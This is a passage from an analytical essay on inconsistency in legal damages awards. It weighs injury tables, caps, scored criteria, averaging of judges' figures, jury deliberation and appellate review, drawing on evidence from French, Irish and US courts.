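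Most published figures on tables and caps measure the size of awards rather than their consistency. The better evidence on consistency comes from outside personal injury, mainly from French child support and American prison sentences. In both, official scales made judges' decisions somewhat more alike, but judges still disagreed a good deal, and the scales sometimes increased the disagreement.

A fair test would compare the relative spread of awards for similar injuries before and after a reform, and allow for changes in the judges and the cases. If a few very generous judges retire, awards will become more alike even though nobody has changed how they decide. Following the same judges through both periods solves that problem. Randomly assigning cases helps allow for changes in the cases, because it gives judges in the same court similar caseloads.

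### Ireland, England and Italy

The Irish guidelines of April 2021 replaced an older list called the Book of Quantum. Their text, reproduced in Legal Guide's *PI Guidelines 2021*, gives "greater consistency in awards" as an aim. In March 2026 the minister responsible for insurance welcomed figures showing that smaller litigated claims cost less under the guidelines than comparable claims under the old list, and took them as a sign of "more consistent and proportionate awards" (Westmeath Examiner, *National Claims Information Database figures show effectiveness of Personal Injuries Guidelines*, 2026). But lower costs are evidence only about the size of awards. Awards can fall without becoming more consistent, as with the three judges in the opening example.

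Other Irish figures also don't show whether people with the same injury now get more similar sums. Motor compensation awarded through the Injuries Resolution Board fell from €178.85 million in 2019 to €105.8 million after the reform, according to the Irish Examiner's *Value of motor liability awards made through Injuries Resolution Board down*. This total also depends on how many people claimed. The Courts Service reported a 45% fall in personal injury awards between 2023 and 2024, which the Irish Examiner's *Personal injury awards fall with new guidelines for payments in effect* linked to the guidelines.

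Insurance data are also weak evidence of whether judges have become more consistent. The Irish Times (2025), citing Central Bank figures, reported that only about 3% of injury claims against employers and public liability policyholders ended in a court award in 2024. Most of the rest settled. Settlements could become more uniform because insurers apply the guidelines mechanically, even if judges still disagree. A noise audit could test whether the guidelines make judges themselves more consistent by giving Irish judges the same files, some with the Book of Quantum and some with the guidelines.

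England's whiplash tariff took effect a month after the Irish guidelines. The Law Society of Ireland's *Minor-injury awards 'still higher in Ireland'* describes a study which found that British measures to cut awards had restored the gap between the two countries' awards to its 2018 level. This result, too, concerns the size of awards rather than their consistency. Part of the tariff's effect on consistency can be deduced from its design, because judges who agree on how long the symptoms lasted have almost no freedom over the amount. They can still disagree about the duration, or about how much to deduct when the claimant has other injuries.

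Italy has had its national table only since March 2025, and judges disagreed about when to use it until the ruling of April 2026. A comparison of awards before and after the table was introduced would therefore have very little data from the later period.

### A French ceiling on dismissal damages

French awards for dismissal without good cause can be compared in both size and spread before and after September 2017, when a binding scale introduced a minimum and a maximum. An employee with five years' service at a firm of more than eleven people, for instance, gets between three and six months' pay. How courts and claimants responded is relevant to any table of damages, although these damages are not mainly for pain.

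For *Evaluation de l'impact du barème d'indemnisation du licenciement sans cause réelle*, Cahuc, Carcillo and colleagues (2024) collected about 260,000 appeal court decisions from 2006 to 2022. The average award and the spread of awards both fell after the reform. The change came from awards to employees with less than five years' service, for whom the new maximum was lower than the old average. Their damages fell by about 1.1 months' pay, from an average of 7.5 months. Because the average also fell, the smaller spread in months of pay doesn't by itself show that awards varied less relative to the average.

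Dismissed employees' total compensation did not fall significantly. They could also claim for unpaid overtime, harassment, or moral and financial harm, and the scale did not limit those sums. Courts also declared more dismissals void, which they can do in cases of harassment or discrimination. The award for a void dismissal is at least six months' pay and has no maximum. Cahuc and colleagues think this shift to awards outside the scale may have greatly limited its effect. They warn that appeals take about four years from the dismissal, so the first cases under the scale may not be typical.

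Bourreau-Dubois, Deffains and colleagues had predicted something like this in *La barémisation de la justice* (2019). They applied the new scale to about 400 awards that a Paris labour court had made before the scale existed, and found that about 60% were above the maximum and 10% below the minimum. They expected employees to respond to the scale by asking for more under other headings.

Injury claimants could do the same. If a table gives little for a sprained back, a lawyer has a reason to add a claim for anxiety. Awards for the back would look consistent from case to case, while the total varied with how many other injuries each lawyer included. An evaluation should therefore measure the spread of both the total and the part the table controls.

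### Forty-eight families and an advisory table

An experiment on child support comes closest to a noise audit of a table for civil awards. In *Do sentencing guidelines result in lower inter-judge disparity?*, Bourreau-Dubois, Doriat-Duban and colleagues (2021) gave 48 short divorce cases to 312 students at the French national school for judges and asked them to set a monthly payment from the father to the mother. About half had the justice ministry's advisory table, which is based on the parents' incomes, the number of children and how much time the children spend with each parent. The rest had no table.

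The researchers report variances, which the following table converts into approximate standard deviations.

| | Without the table | With the table |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment | €146.60 | €150.30 |
| Standard deviation among judges in the same case | €32 | €29 |
| That deviation as a share of the average payment | 22% | 19% |
| Standard deviation between the averages for different cases | €35 | €41 |

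The spread of payments within cases fell by about an eighth. Since the size of payments hardly changed, this is a real but modest gain in consistency. The differences between cases grew by about a sixth, because the trainee judges responded more strongly to the parents' incomes when they had a table showing how much incomes should matter.

The table narrowed the spread of awards in 35 of the 48 cases but widened it in the other 13. It narrowed the spread most when the parents' proposals were far apart, such as an offer of €100 against a request for €300. It widened the spread most when the father earned much more than the mother but she had asked for only €150. The table's figure was then higher than her request, but French procedure forbids judges to award more than a party asks for. Some participants followed the table and others followed the rule. Across all the cases, payments above the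 mother's request rose from 3% of decisions to 9%.

Damages courts could have the same problem if a claimant asks for less than the bracket suggests. A new table that doesn't fit the rules judges already follow gives them another reason to disagree.

Results from real French courts were less clear. Bourreau-Dubois, Deffains and colleagues compared decisions from before and after the child-support table appeared in 2010, and their findings often depended on the statistical method. The findings that varied least between methods resembled those of the experiment. Payments became more alike when the parents' proposals were far apart, and less alike when the father was much richer. In a survey of 161 family judges, nine out of ten had used the table in the past year, so the mixed results probably don't mean that judges ignored it.

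Injury tables are harder to apply than child support tables. A parent's income can be read from a payslip, but somebody has to assess how much pain a claimant feels before using an injury table.

### Prison sentences before, during and after binding guidelines

The largest natural experiment comes from American federal courts, where sentencing guidelines were binding from 1987 to 2005. A 1974 noise audit helped prompt the guidelines. Fifty federal judges read identical files on convicted offenders, and their sentences in one case ranged from three to twenty years in prison.

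The guidelines use a grid of 258 boxes. The judge scores the seriousness of the crime and the offender's criminal record, and the box where the two scores meet gives the sentencing range in months. The top of each range is at most 25% above the bottom, and judges could go outside the range only in limited circumstances.

In *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (1999), Anderson, Kling and Stith used 77,201 cases from 26 court offices that appeared to assign cases at random. They estimated the difference in average sentence between two typical judges in the same office, after allowing for chance differences in the cases each judge got. The difference fell from about 17% in 1986–87 to about 11% in 1988–93.

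The average sentence rose from 29 months to 35, but the gap between judges shrank from 4.9 months to 3.9. If the gap had stayed at 17% of the average sentence, it would have grown to about six months. The gap also narrowed among judges who served in both periods, from 17–18% to between 8% and 13%, so the arrival of new judges doesn't explain the change. Nor does the growing share of drug cases, which the researchers adjusted for.

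The guidelines may not explain all of the improvement. Congress had introduced severe minimum sentences for drug crimes in 1986, and Anderson and colleagues suspect that these contributed substantially. The guidelines covered only crimes committed after they took effect, so about half of the cases filed in 1988 and 1989 did not fall under them. Before 1987, parole boards had also evened out some of the differences in time served, so consistency in time served may have improved less than consistency in sentences.

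Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback (1999) reached a similar conclusion using a different method in *Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparity*. The judge's identity accounted for 2.32% of the variation in sentences in 1984–85 and 1.24% in 1994–95. Both figures are small because the crimes differ so much. As Anderson and colleagues point out, a small share of the total variation can still mean a difference of months in prison for a particular offender.

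In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in *United States v. Booker*, and in 2007 two further rulings made it harder for appeal courts to overturn sentences outside the range. *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang, 2013) examines what happened next, using about 270,000 cases from courthouses that passed a test for random assignment. The second and third columns below show how much longer a sentence was when the judge was one standard deviation harsher than average. The last column shows how much more likely a judge one standard deviation more lenient was to give a sentence below the official range, excluding reductions that prosecutors requested.

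| Period and status of the guidelines | All prison sentences | No mandatory minimum charged | Below-range sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2003, binding | 2.6 months | 1.6 months | 4.3 points |
| 2003–2005, binding, with stricter appeals | 4.0 months | 3.2 months | 3.2 points |
| 2005–2007, advisory | 4.7 months | 2.4 months | 5.9 points |
| 2007–2009, advisory, with looser appeals | 5.3 months | 3.3 months | 7.4 points |

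Differences between judges doubled between Yang's first period and the last. Average sentences were falling after 2005, so the gap grew as a share of the average sentence as well as in months. Yang concludes that the doubling came after the guidelines became advisory, but about half of the increase had already happened by 2003–2005, when they were still binding. Among cases without a mandatory minimum, judges differed almost as much in the second period as in the last. The figures on below-range sentences are stronger evidence. Judges differed least on these when appeal courts checked departures most strictly, and more than twice as much once appeal courts had become less strict.

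Prosecutors' choices also affected the results. The published version of the study, Yang (2014), finds that prosecutors seem to have decided when to charge a mandatory minimum partly based on which judge had the case. Judges appointed after 2005 also appeared to follow the guidelines less closely than those who had served when they were binding. An advisory scale may therefore become less effective as new judges replace those who once had to follow it.

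### From prison terms to damages

The sentencing results suggest that a binding scale can reduce level noise, perhaps by about a third, and that appeals against departures help keep it low. They don't show what happens to pattern noise, because the main estimates compare judges' average sentences, which can match even when the judges disagree about individual cases.

The sentencing ranges are also much narrower than many injury brackets. The English bracket for tetraplegia is about as narrow as a range in the American sentencing grid, but the one for epilepsy is far wider. If damages tables work like sentencing guidelines, they should reduce variation in awards more for tetraplegia than for epilepsy.

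A sentencing judge usually scores recorded facts, such as the weight of the drugs or the number of previous convictions. Pain and distress have no such record, so judges can still disagree more about damages when they score an injury. But an injury judge who gives an unusual award normally has to explain it to a court that can compare it with the table. That review is closer to the stricter sentencing appeals of 2003–2005 than to those that came later.

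Lawyers and doctors play a role in injury claims similar to that of prosecutors in criminal cases. If a table limits a judge's discretion, the award depends more on the lawyers who decide which injuries to plead and the doctors who rate them. A study that compared only judges would miss any noise that had shifted from judges to lawyers and doctors.

### What a cap does to the worst injured

Unlike a table, a cap affects only awards that would otherwise exceed it. Suppose three judges value three injuries as shown below, in thousands of pounds, and the legislature then caps awards at £250,000.

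| | Minor injury | Serious injury | Catastrophic injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awards without a cap | 10, 20, 30 | 100, 200, 300 | 400, 800, 1,200 |
| Awards with the cap | 10, 20, 30 | 100, 200, 250 | 250, 250, 250 |
| Relative spread, before and after | 41%, 41% | 41%, 34% | 41%, 0% |
| Change in the average award | none | −8% | −69% |

The cap produces identical awards for the catastrophic injury, but it cuts the average award by more than two-thirds. The award for the minor injury still depends on the judge as much as before. The cap also undermines vertical equity, because the average award for the catastrophic injury falls from four times the average for the serious one to less than one and a half times.

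Bavli and Mozer also criticise caps for dealing only with extreme cases, and only with excessive awards, which leaves out people whose awards are too low. Research cited by Hans and colleagues finds that American caps reduce what defendants pay but disproportionately affect the most seriously injured claimants. That finding concerns the size of awards rather than their consistency. The experiment with mock jurors described earlier gives reason to doubt that caps improve consistency, since telling jurors about a cap made awards for minor injuries vary more.

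Caps also take a larger share of the award from people with small financial losses. The jury gave Lillian Walters, the mother whose surgeon left a hole in her oesophagus, $2 million, of which about $59,000 was for medical bills. A $250,000 cap on the rest would have cut her total by about 85%. If she had suffered the same injury and pain but also lost $1.5 million in wages, the cap would have cut her total by about 48%.

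### Objections to standard amounts

Critics of tables worry that they treat different cases alike. Hans and colleagues warn that a schedule may reduce variability "at the expense of validity", and they have the same worry about comparable cases. Studies that compare judges can't detect this problem. If a table gave a pianist the same sum for losing a finger as someone who rarely used that hand, and every judge followed it, the measured noise would be zero.

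The child-support experiment partly answers the objection, because the table there increased the differences between cases by making judges pay attention to the facts it listed. Facts missing from the list may get less attention than before. So the objection is persuasive against a short table with a few fixed amounts, but much weaker against one that includes the things people think should count. A court can test a table by asking judges to rank cases without it and seeing whether the table's amounts follow the same order.

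A related complaint is that claimants lose individual attention. Bavli and Mozer cite the traditional view that a jury of ordinary people should tailor the sum to the particular victim. The concern about tailoring also applies where judges set the award, and many judges feel strongly about keeping their discretion. In a 2010 US Sentencing Commission survey of federal trial judges, 75% said the advisory guidelines best achieved the purposes of sentencing, and only 3% preferred the binding version.

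Judges' experience deserves weight, but they are not well placed to see the inconsistency that binding rules address, because each sees their own careful reasoning and rarely what a colleague would have awarded in the same case. An award can also reflect the judge's temperament as much as the claimant's life. If one judge would give a choir singer £5,000 for losing her hobby and another would give her nothing, it is hard to say that her award is tailored to her, even if both would consider her case individually.

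The objection about the level of awards is more serious in practice. If a table is too low, every claimant gets too little, whereas erratic awards give at least some claimants enough. A table sets the level of awards as well as making them uniform, and governments may care more about the level. In France, the new maximum was below what most of the sampled Paris employees had been getting. In Ireland, the judges' proposed 16.7% increase never reached a vote in parliament.

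A table that sets awards too low is easier to correct than the personal scales of hundreds of judges, because one decision can raise every figure. But whoever controls that decision can refuse to make it. Automatic increases for inflation, like Italy's, at least keep awards from losing real value when an update is delayed.

An insurer that pays thousands of claims saves money on each one if the table falls by 5%, so it will spend time and money lobbying for lower amounts. Future claimants can't organise against this because they don't yet know who they are. Parziale, who favours strict standardisation, accepts that insurers and other powerful interests might capture a standard table. Insurers already have some influence without a table, since they appear in court repeatedly and can choose which cases to settle or appeal, but a table lets them concentrate their lobbying on one document. Safeguards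 could include publishing the awards on which the amounts are based and having a body with no financial stake draft the table. Judging a reform by its effect on relative spread would also help, because ministers who treat lower costs as proof of consistency will count a table that merely underpays people as a success.

### Individual and collective arbitrariness

In reply to these objections, Parziale argues that pain has no correct price, so any figure is arbitrary, whether it comes from a table or from a judge deciding without one. On this view, choosing between discretion and standardisation means choosing between individual arbitrariness, where the sum depends on who decides the case, and collective arbitrariness, where a community settles on a figure and applies it to everyone.

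When an arbitrary figure is set collectively rather than by each judge, claimants with similar injuries get similar sums, and the public can see the figure and argue about it. This is better only if the process for choosing the figure is fair, so the danger of capture by interest groups is very important to the argument. The contrast between collective and individual choice is also a little too sharp for England, where judges without a binding table still share a scale built up from past decisions.

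Parziale then argues that strict standardisation could make awards more personal. The table would set a uniform baseline for each injury and add a stated sum for each personal factor. The factors would have to be numerous, specific, objective and easy to establish. For example, a table might set a baseline of £40,000 for a hand injury and add £6,000 if it is the claimant's dominant hand, £4,000 if he can no longer lift his young children, and £3,000 if he has had to give up an instrument he played every week. A claimant with all three factors would get £53,000 from any judge who accepted those facts. Under an ordinary bracket of £40,000 to £60,000, one judge might add a large sum for the loss of the instrument and another might not mention it.

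More factors mean more findings of fact, and judges may disagree about each. If the factors are small, this needn't matter much. Suppose there are ten, each worth £2,000, and two judges disagree about any one of them in a tenth of cases. If those disagreements are independent, the judges' totals will typically differ by about £2,000, because some disagreements cancel out and most factors cause none. A single factor worth £20,000 would be riskier, since one disagreement would change the award by the full £20,000.

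The harder problem is that the factors easiest to verify may not be the ones that matter most. A court can more easily confirm that someone played the violin every week than that he lies awake in fear of another accident, so a list restricted to objective facts might cover the violin and neglect the fear. The French dismissal cases also suggest that people adapt to what a scale does and doesn't pay for. If a scale added £3,000 for playing an instrument, for example, more claimants would say they had played one.

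A court could test the idea before adopting it by giving one group of judges a bracket and another a baseline with a set money value for each factor, both designed to produce the same average award. If the second group's awards varied less for the same claimant and more between different claimants than the first group's, that would be good evidence for Parziale's view that equality and personalisation are compatible.

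## Do separate scores and averaged opinions reduce the variation?

A court can change how judges arrive at damages instead of fixing the amounts. It can have a judge score each aspect of an injury before naming a sum, or ask several judges for a sum and average their answers. Averaging reduces noise by a calculable amount, provided the judges form their opinions separately. Scoring makes job interviewers agree more, but it will probably reduce variation in damages much less unless the court links the scores to sums of money.

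### Scoring first, deciding later

*A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and the business scholar Dan Lovallo, describes a scoring method called the mediating assessments protocol. The three designed it for business decisions, such as whether to buy a competitor. The decision-makers first agree on a handful of criteria. They then score each criterion using only the facts that bear on it, and try not to let one score influence another. They don't discuss the overall decision until they have all the scores.

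Separate scores are meant to hold back first impressions. People form an overall impression early, on little evidence, and then read later facts as support for it. For example, a judge who first sees a claimant limp into court in tears may take an ambiguous medical report as proof of severe pain. If the judge had first read that the claimant went skiing last winter, the same report might have seemed to show that the pain was not severe.

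Kahneman tried an early form of the method in the Israeli army in 1956. Interviewers' general ratings of recruits had predicted later performance poorly, so he replaced them with separate scores for six qualities, including sense of duty, energy and punctuality. A simple average of the six scores predicted performance better than the general ratings had. An intuitive rating also became useful when given after the scores, and the two together predicted best. The protocol therefore allows an intuitive judgment once the separate scores are complete.

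In a damages case, the criteria might be how bad the injury is, how long it will last and how much it interferes with ordinary activities. According to Hans and colleagues, the trial consultant Ball advises lawyers to explain these three elements to jurors. A judge following the protocol would score the pain from the evidence about pain and write the score down before considering the lost activities.

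The protocol's designers prefer comparisons to grades. A venture capital firm that uses the method assesses a founder's technical skill by asking which founders on a list of familiar names this one most resembles, instead of giving an A or a B. A judge could likewise decide whether the claimant's pain was closer to that of a past claimant with a crushed foot or one with a sprained ankle.

Members of the firm told Lovallo and his co-authors that the method saved time and had led to better decisions on several investments. But the article says the quantitative effects "will take years to assess". Most of the evidence for scoring comes from hiring.

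### Evidence from job interviews

In an unstructured interview, the interviewer forms an overall opinion of the candidate without the separate ratings used in a structured interview. Researchers have measured how well each kind of interview predicts job performance and how closely interviewers agree about the same candidate. On both measures, 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| | Unstructured | Structured |
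|---|---|---|
| Prediction of job performance, 1998 estimate | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Prediction of job performance, revised estimate | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Agreement between individual interviewers | 0.37 | 0.59 |

*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) provides the revised estimates. Employers see only the performance of the people they hire, who differ less from one another than the applicants did, so researchers adjust their results upwards. Sackett and colleagues found that earlier researchers had often adjusted too much. Structured interviews now have the highest average figure of the selection methods compared, but the results vary a lot between settings, and in about a tenth of them the figure would be below 0.18.

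The last row matters more for noise. It comes from a 1995 analysis by Conway, Jako and Goodman, which Judge, Higgins and Cable describe in a review of interview research. An agreement of 0.37 means differences between candidates account for 37% of the variation in interviewers' scores, and most of the remaining 63% is noise. With highly structured interviews, that 63% falls to 41%. If scores are equally spread in both kinds of interview, the standard deviation of the noise falls by about a fifth.

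Even that may be optimistic. *Employment Interview Reliability* (Huffcutt, Culbertson and Weyhrauch, 2013) combined 125 results with a total sample of 32,428. Agreement averaged 0.74 among interviewers on the same panel but only 0.44 among those who interviewed the candidate separately. Agreement in highly structured separate interviews was lower than the researchers had expected.

Members of an interview panel all hear the same answers, whereas interviewers who see a candidate separately may see them on better or worse days. Claimants also give evidence better on some days than others. A noise audit in which every judge reads the same file resembles a panel interview, so it may understate how much awards would vary if the claimant gave evidence separately to each judge.

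Employers can also check scores against later performance and drop any criterion that doesn't predict it. Courts can't do this, because no later event shows whether they scored a claimant's pain correctly.

### Scores without amounts

In the study by Wissler and colleagues, judges' assessments of severity were already fairly predictable, but their awards were much less so. This is the main reason to doubt that scoring will help, because a criteria sheet improves the assessment of severity without changing how judges turn it into an award.

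Suppose that disagreement about severity alone would give awards a relative spread of 20%, and disagreement about money alone would give them a spread of 50%. If the two are independent, the squares of the two spreads add, and the total spread is about 54%. A criteria sheet that halved the disagreement about severity would reduce the total only to about 51%, whereas halving the disagreement about money would reduce it to about 32%.

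In the large study of group discussion mentioned earlier, *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman had mock juries of six set punitive damages and rate how severely the defendant deserved punishment, from zero to eight. Some juries agreed on the rating first and others on the dollar amount. The order made no significant difference, so agreeing on a rating first did little to steady the awards. Among juries that settled on a rating of exactly four, labelled "substantial" punishment, a tenth awarded $200,000 or less and another tenth awarded $5 million or more.

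The participants were lay people punishing companies, and they gave one overall rating rather than separate scores. But the concussion experiments by Hans and colleagues, described earlier, support the same conclusion for compensation, since dollar amounts made awards for the severe injury more alike whether or not severity was also described in words.

Scoring might help more in real trials than these experiments suggest. If conflicting evidence at trial makes judges disagree more about severity, there is more disagreement for a criteria sheet to remove.

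A court could also attach amounts of money to the scores, through a formula or by listing past awards beside the cases that judges use for comparison. Judges would then use the scores to look up awards in a table, and as with any table, someone would have to decide who sets the amounts.

### Halo effects and disputed weights

Separate scores are useful only if each is judged independently of the others. The halo effect is the tendency of one impression to influence judgments of unrelated qualities. Greene, in *Psychological issues in the civil trial*, describes experiments in which mock jurors let the severity of the injury affect whether they held the defendant liable, and let the defendant's bad conduct affect how much compensation they awarded, although the law treats liability and compensation as separate questions. In the mock trial about the plasterer with lung disease, Diamond and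 colleagues also found that jurors who favoured larger sums for injuries in general were more likely to hold the company liable.

Five separate scores may be no more reliable than one if the judge's general impression of the claimant affects them all, which is known as the halo effect. Suppose a judge scores five criteria, and each score has an error with a standard deviation of one point. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the average of the five has a standard deviation of 0.45 points. If sympathy for the claimant raises all five scores by the same amount, the errors don't cancel and the standard deviation stays at one point. Writing down each score before reading the next part of the evidence should reduce this effect. A court could also give different criteria to different people, though that would be expensive.

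Judges who agree on every score can still disagree about what matters most. Suppose two judges give the same claimant the following scores out of ten, and the court awards £10,000 a point.

| | Score | Judge G's weight | Judge H's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical pain | 6 | 40% | 10% |
| Duration | 8 | 30% | 20% |
| Lost activities | 4 | 20% | 30% |
| Psychological harm | 2 | 10% | 40% |
| Weighted score | | 5.8 | 4.2 |
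| Award | | £58,000 | £42,000 |

The £16,000 difference is pattern noise. For a claimant with little pain but severe psychological harm, Judge H would award the larger sum.

Lovallo and his co-authors advise against explicit weights, because executives reject them as too mechanical and because criteria can interact. That is workable for a company that makes one decision at a time, but in a court system it would leave each judge free to weigh the scores differently. Fixed weights would remove this source of noise, but someone has to choose them, and whether a year of anxiety should count for as much as a year of back pain is partly a moral question. Equal weights, as in the army's simple average, are at least easy to state and criticise.

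### Making judges explain the figure

Many legal systems already require judges to give reasons, so a duty to explain the sum would be easy to introduce. But there seems to be no published experiment comparing the damages judges set with and without such a duty, or with and without a criteria sheet. The nearest evidence is discouraging, because in the case about the racist supervisor, the irrelevant television figure influenced American judges just as much when they had to explain their awards.

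An article on the legal website JD Supra describes three studies by Reed, Hans and Reyna (2019) in which 763 mock jurors explained their awards for pain and suffering. Only three factors predicted how much they gave. This finding shows which reasons go with large awards, but not whether giving reasons makes awards more alike.

Requiring judges to give reasons probably matters less than specifying what those reasons must cover. Taiwanese judges, for example, give reasons that usually don't connect the facts to the figure. A stricter duty would require judges to name the past award or bracket they started from and to put an amount on each adjustment. A judge might have to write that similar fractures usually bring £30,000, that the claimant's lasting limp adds £8,000 and that her quick return to work takes off £3,000.

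This would at least show a higher court where two judges disagreed. It could also produce false precision if judges first choose £35,000 and then invent adjustments to reach it. A noise audit could compare the two kinds of duty by giving judges the same files but different instructions about giving reasons.

### The arithmetic of averaging

Averaging works on both steps of the award at once, because it doesn't matter whether two judges differ about the pain or about the money. Suppose that single judges' awards for one injury have a standard deviation *s*. If a court averages the awards of *n* judges, the variance of the result is:

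*s*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

Here *r* is the correlation between the judges' departures from the typical award. The formula follows from adding up the awards. The variance of the total contains *s*² once for each judge and *r* × *s*² once for each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs of judges. Dividing the total by *n* to get the average divides its variance by *n*².

If a court picks judges at random and each decides alone, *r* is zero. It becomes positive when something pushes the judges on one panel in the same direction but not those on another. The presiding judge may have announced a figure first, for example, or one claimant's lawyer may have asked for an unusually large sum. With a standard deviation of £30,000 for a single judge, the averages would have these standard deviations:

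| Judges | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £30,000 | £30,000 | £30,000 |
| 2 | £21,200 | £24,200 | £26,800 |
| 3 | £17,300 | £21,900 | £25,700 |
| 6 | £12,200 | £19,400 | £24,500 |
| 12 | £8,700 | £18,000 | £23,900 |

Averaging the opinions of three independent judges reduces the noise more than averaging those of twelve judges whose opinions have a correlation of 0.3. At that correlation, even a thousand judges could not bring the noise below about £16,400. A court therefore gains more from keeping judges' opinions separate than from adding judges.

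A bias that every judge in the country shares doesn't appear in *r* at all, because it moves every panel equally.

Courts would also have to decide how to combine the figures. If three judges propose £20,000, £30,000 and £100,000, the mean is £50,000 and the median is £30,000. A judge can raise the mean by £10,000 by adding £30,000 to his or her own proposal, but a judge who is already above the middle figure cannot raise the median by proposing more. However, because a few awards are very high, switching to medians would lower the average award, and claimants could fairly object that a reform meant to make awards more consistent had cut their compensation.

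The drawback is the cost of two more judges, though they could work from the trial judge's findings about the injury instead of sitting through the trial. A cheaper option is to ask one judge for a figure twice, some weeks apart, and average the two. This reduces only occasion noise, because the judge's general generosity and settled views affect both figures.

### One experienced judge or twelve beginners?

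The formula complicates the comparison between judges and juries. Diamond and colleagues point out that a judge sitting alone pools no opinions, and they favour juries of twelve over juries of six for the same reason. Michael Saks, who worked on both their study and the one by Wissler and colleagues, has argued elsewhere that juries should vary less than judges simply because they have more members.

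Wissler and colleagues compared single judges with simulated juries, which combined the separate awards of several jurors. The judges' awards had a standard deviation of about $2.3 million in Illinois and $1.5 million in New York. If all of that spread were noise, the average of twelve independent jurors' awards would vary less than a single judge's award as long as the standard deviation of individual jurors' awards was less than about 3.5 times that of the judges', or about $8 million in Illinois and $5.2 million in New York.

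Schkade and colleagues think judges may nonetheless vary less, because their experience of many cases gives them the reference point that jurors lack. They also quote MacCoun's objection that a real jury is not quite a random sample. A court could combine the benefits of experience and averaging by averaging the figures of several judges. On the same assumption, the average of three Illinois judges' figures would have a standard deviation of about $1.3 million.

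A simulated jury also never talks. Its members' figures go straight into the average, whereas real jurors argue until they agree.

### What discussion does to the figures

Two large experiments appear to give conflicting results on the effect of discussion. In the trial about the plasterer, Diamond and colleagues compared the amounts jurors would have awarded for pain and suffering before discussion to the amounts their juries of six awarded afterwards. The jurors' figures below limit the most extreme 3% of awards.

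| | Single jurors (97 awards) | Juries (24 awards) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $291,660 | $486,097 |
| Median | $100,000 | $162,500 |
| Standard deviation | $521,359 | $714,556 |
| Relative spread | 179% | 147% |

Discussion raised awards and made them vary more in dollars but less in proportion to their size. In an earlier experiment on antitrust damages, which compensate for financial loss, variation in proportion to award size fell from 82% among jurors to 45% among juries, and variation in dollars also fell.

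Schkade and colleagues found what looks like the opposite for punitive damages. Across 401 juries and fifteen cases, jury awards had a standard deviation of $14.1 million, compared with $2.7 million for the medians of the same jurors' individual awards before discussion. Jury awards varied more than these medians in every case, and the researchers concluded that discussion makes awards more erratic.

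Much of the conflict arises because the studies made different comparisons. Diamond and colleagues compared juries with single jurors, while Schkade and colleagues compared juries with medians of six jurors. Those medians vary less than single awards because they combine several opinions, so a jury can vary less than one of its members but more than the median of all six.

The measure of spread also differs. Discussion raised the punitive awards, especially in the worst cases. Juries gave about the same as individuals in the five cases with the lowest awards, twice as much in the middle five, and about five times as much in the top five. Larger awards nearly always vary more in dollars. When Schkade and colleagues plotted each case's standard deviation against its mean, juries and individuals fell on nearly the same line, so most of the extra variation came from the higher awards and little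 from the unpredictability of discussion.

On a logarithmic scale, which measures proportional differences, their results favour juries over single jurors. Differences between the cases accounted for 31% of the variation in individuals' awards and 54% of the variation in juries' awards. Part of that rise may be due to discussion pushing awards in mild and serious cases further apart. But if the researchers had averaged the logarithms of six separate awards, the noise would have fallen to a sixth, and by the averaging formula the cases would have accounted for about 73% of the variation. Discussion thus seems to provide only part of the benefit of having six opinions.

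The plasterer's case fits this pattern. Averaging six independent awards should have cut the relative spread from 179% to about 73%, but after discussion it was still 147%. Diamond and colleagues suggest that jurors may have pooled their views poorly because they had expert testimony to guide them on economic losses but nothing similar for pain. That can't be the whole explanation, since the relative spread of economic damages fell only from 84% to 78%. With just 24 jury awards, chance could explain much of why both spreads fell less than expected.

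Psychologists call the push towards extremes group polarisation, and explain it in two main ways. People who think of themselves as tough on wrongdoers may become tougher still once they learn that others are just as tough. A group that leans one way also hears more arguments on that side. Schkade and colleagues think it highly likely that the same would happen with pain and emotional distress, although they tested only punitive damages. If judges behave similarly, a panel that discusses a catastrophic injury before anyone writes down a figure might award more than its members would have awarded alone.

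### Panels of judges

Panels normally exist so that judges can discuss a case, which makes them an imperfect way to average opinions. Suppose three judges hear a claim and the presiding judge opens by suggesting £80,000. If the others move so far towards that figure that *r* reaches 0.8, the three opinions are worth only about 1.15 independent ones, and the court has tripled its costs for very little reduction in variation.

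To measure the noise between panels, researchers would have to give the same case to several panels and compare their awards. Agreement within one panel would not reveal this noise. The job interviewers who sat together agreed far more than those who worked separately, but a second panel might have rated the same candidate quite differently.

Courts could keep discussion and still get most of the benefit of averaging. Each judge would write down a sum before the panel meets. The panel would then discuss the facts, since one judge may have missed something important in the medical evidence. Afterwards each judge would write down a final sum, and the court would award the average. Comparing the two sets of figures would show whether discussion brought the judges' sums closer together or only raised them all.

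### Appeals and comparison with other awards

Appeals give some awards a second opinion, but the higher court usually replaces the first figure or leaves it alone instead of averaging the two. The effect on noise therefore depends on how readily it intervenes. Suppose a court reviews the seven awards described at the start, which ran from £20,000 to £85,000, and reduces anything over £60,000 to that amount. Only the highest award changes. The average falls from £40,000 to about £36,400 and the standard deviation from £20,000 to about £12,500. The relative spread therefore falls from 50% to 34%, but the middle half of the awards spans the same range as before.

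A court that corrects only high awards makes awards smaller as well as more alike. New York's standard for reviewing awards covers those that are "excessive or inadequate", so courts can also correct low ones. Diamond and colleagues describe how Judge Weinstein, a federal trial judge, applied it in *Geressy v Digital Equipment Corp* (1997). He compared the jury's award for pain and suffering with awards for similar injuries in a list of cases the parties had supplied.

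The parties have an incentive to give the reviewing judge only the cases that suit them. David Baldus and colleagues proposed in 1995 that each state build a database of awards, so that the judge could see where the disputed award falls among all comparable cases. Hans and colleagues also warn that the judge may simply replace the jury's intuition with his or her own. The judge has also seen the original figure, so the two opinions are not independent.

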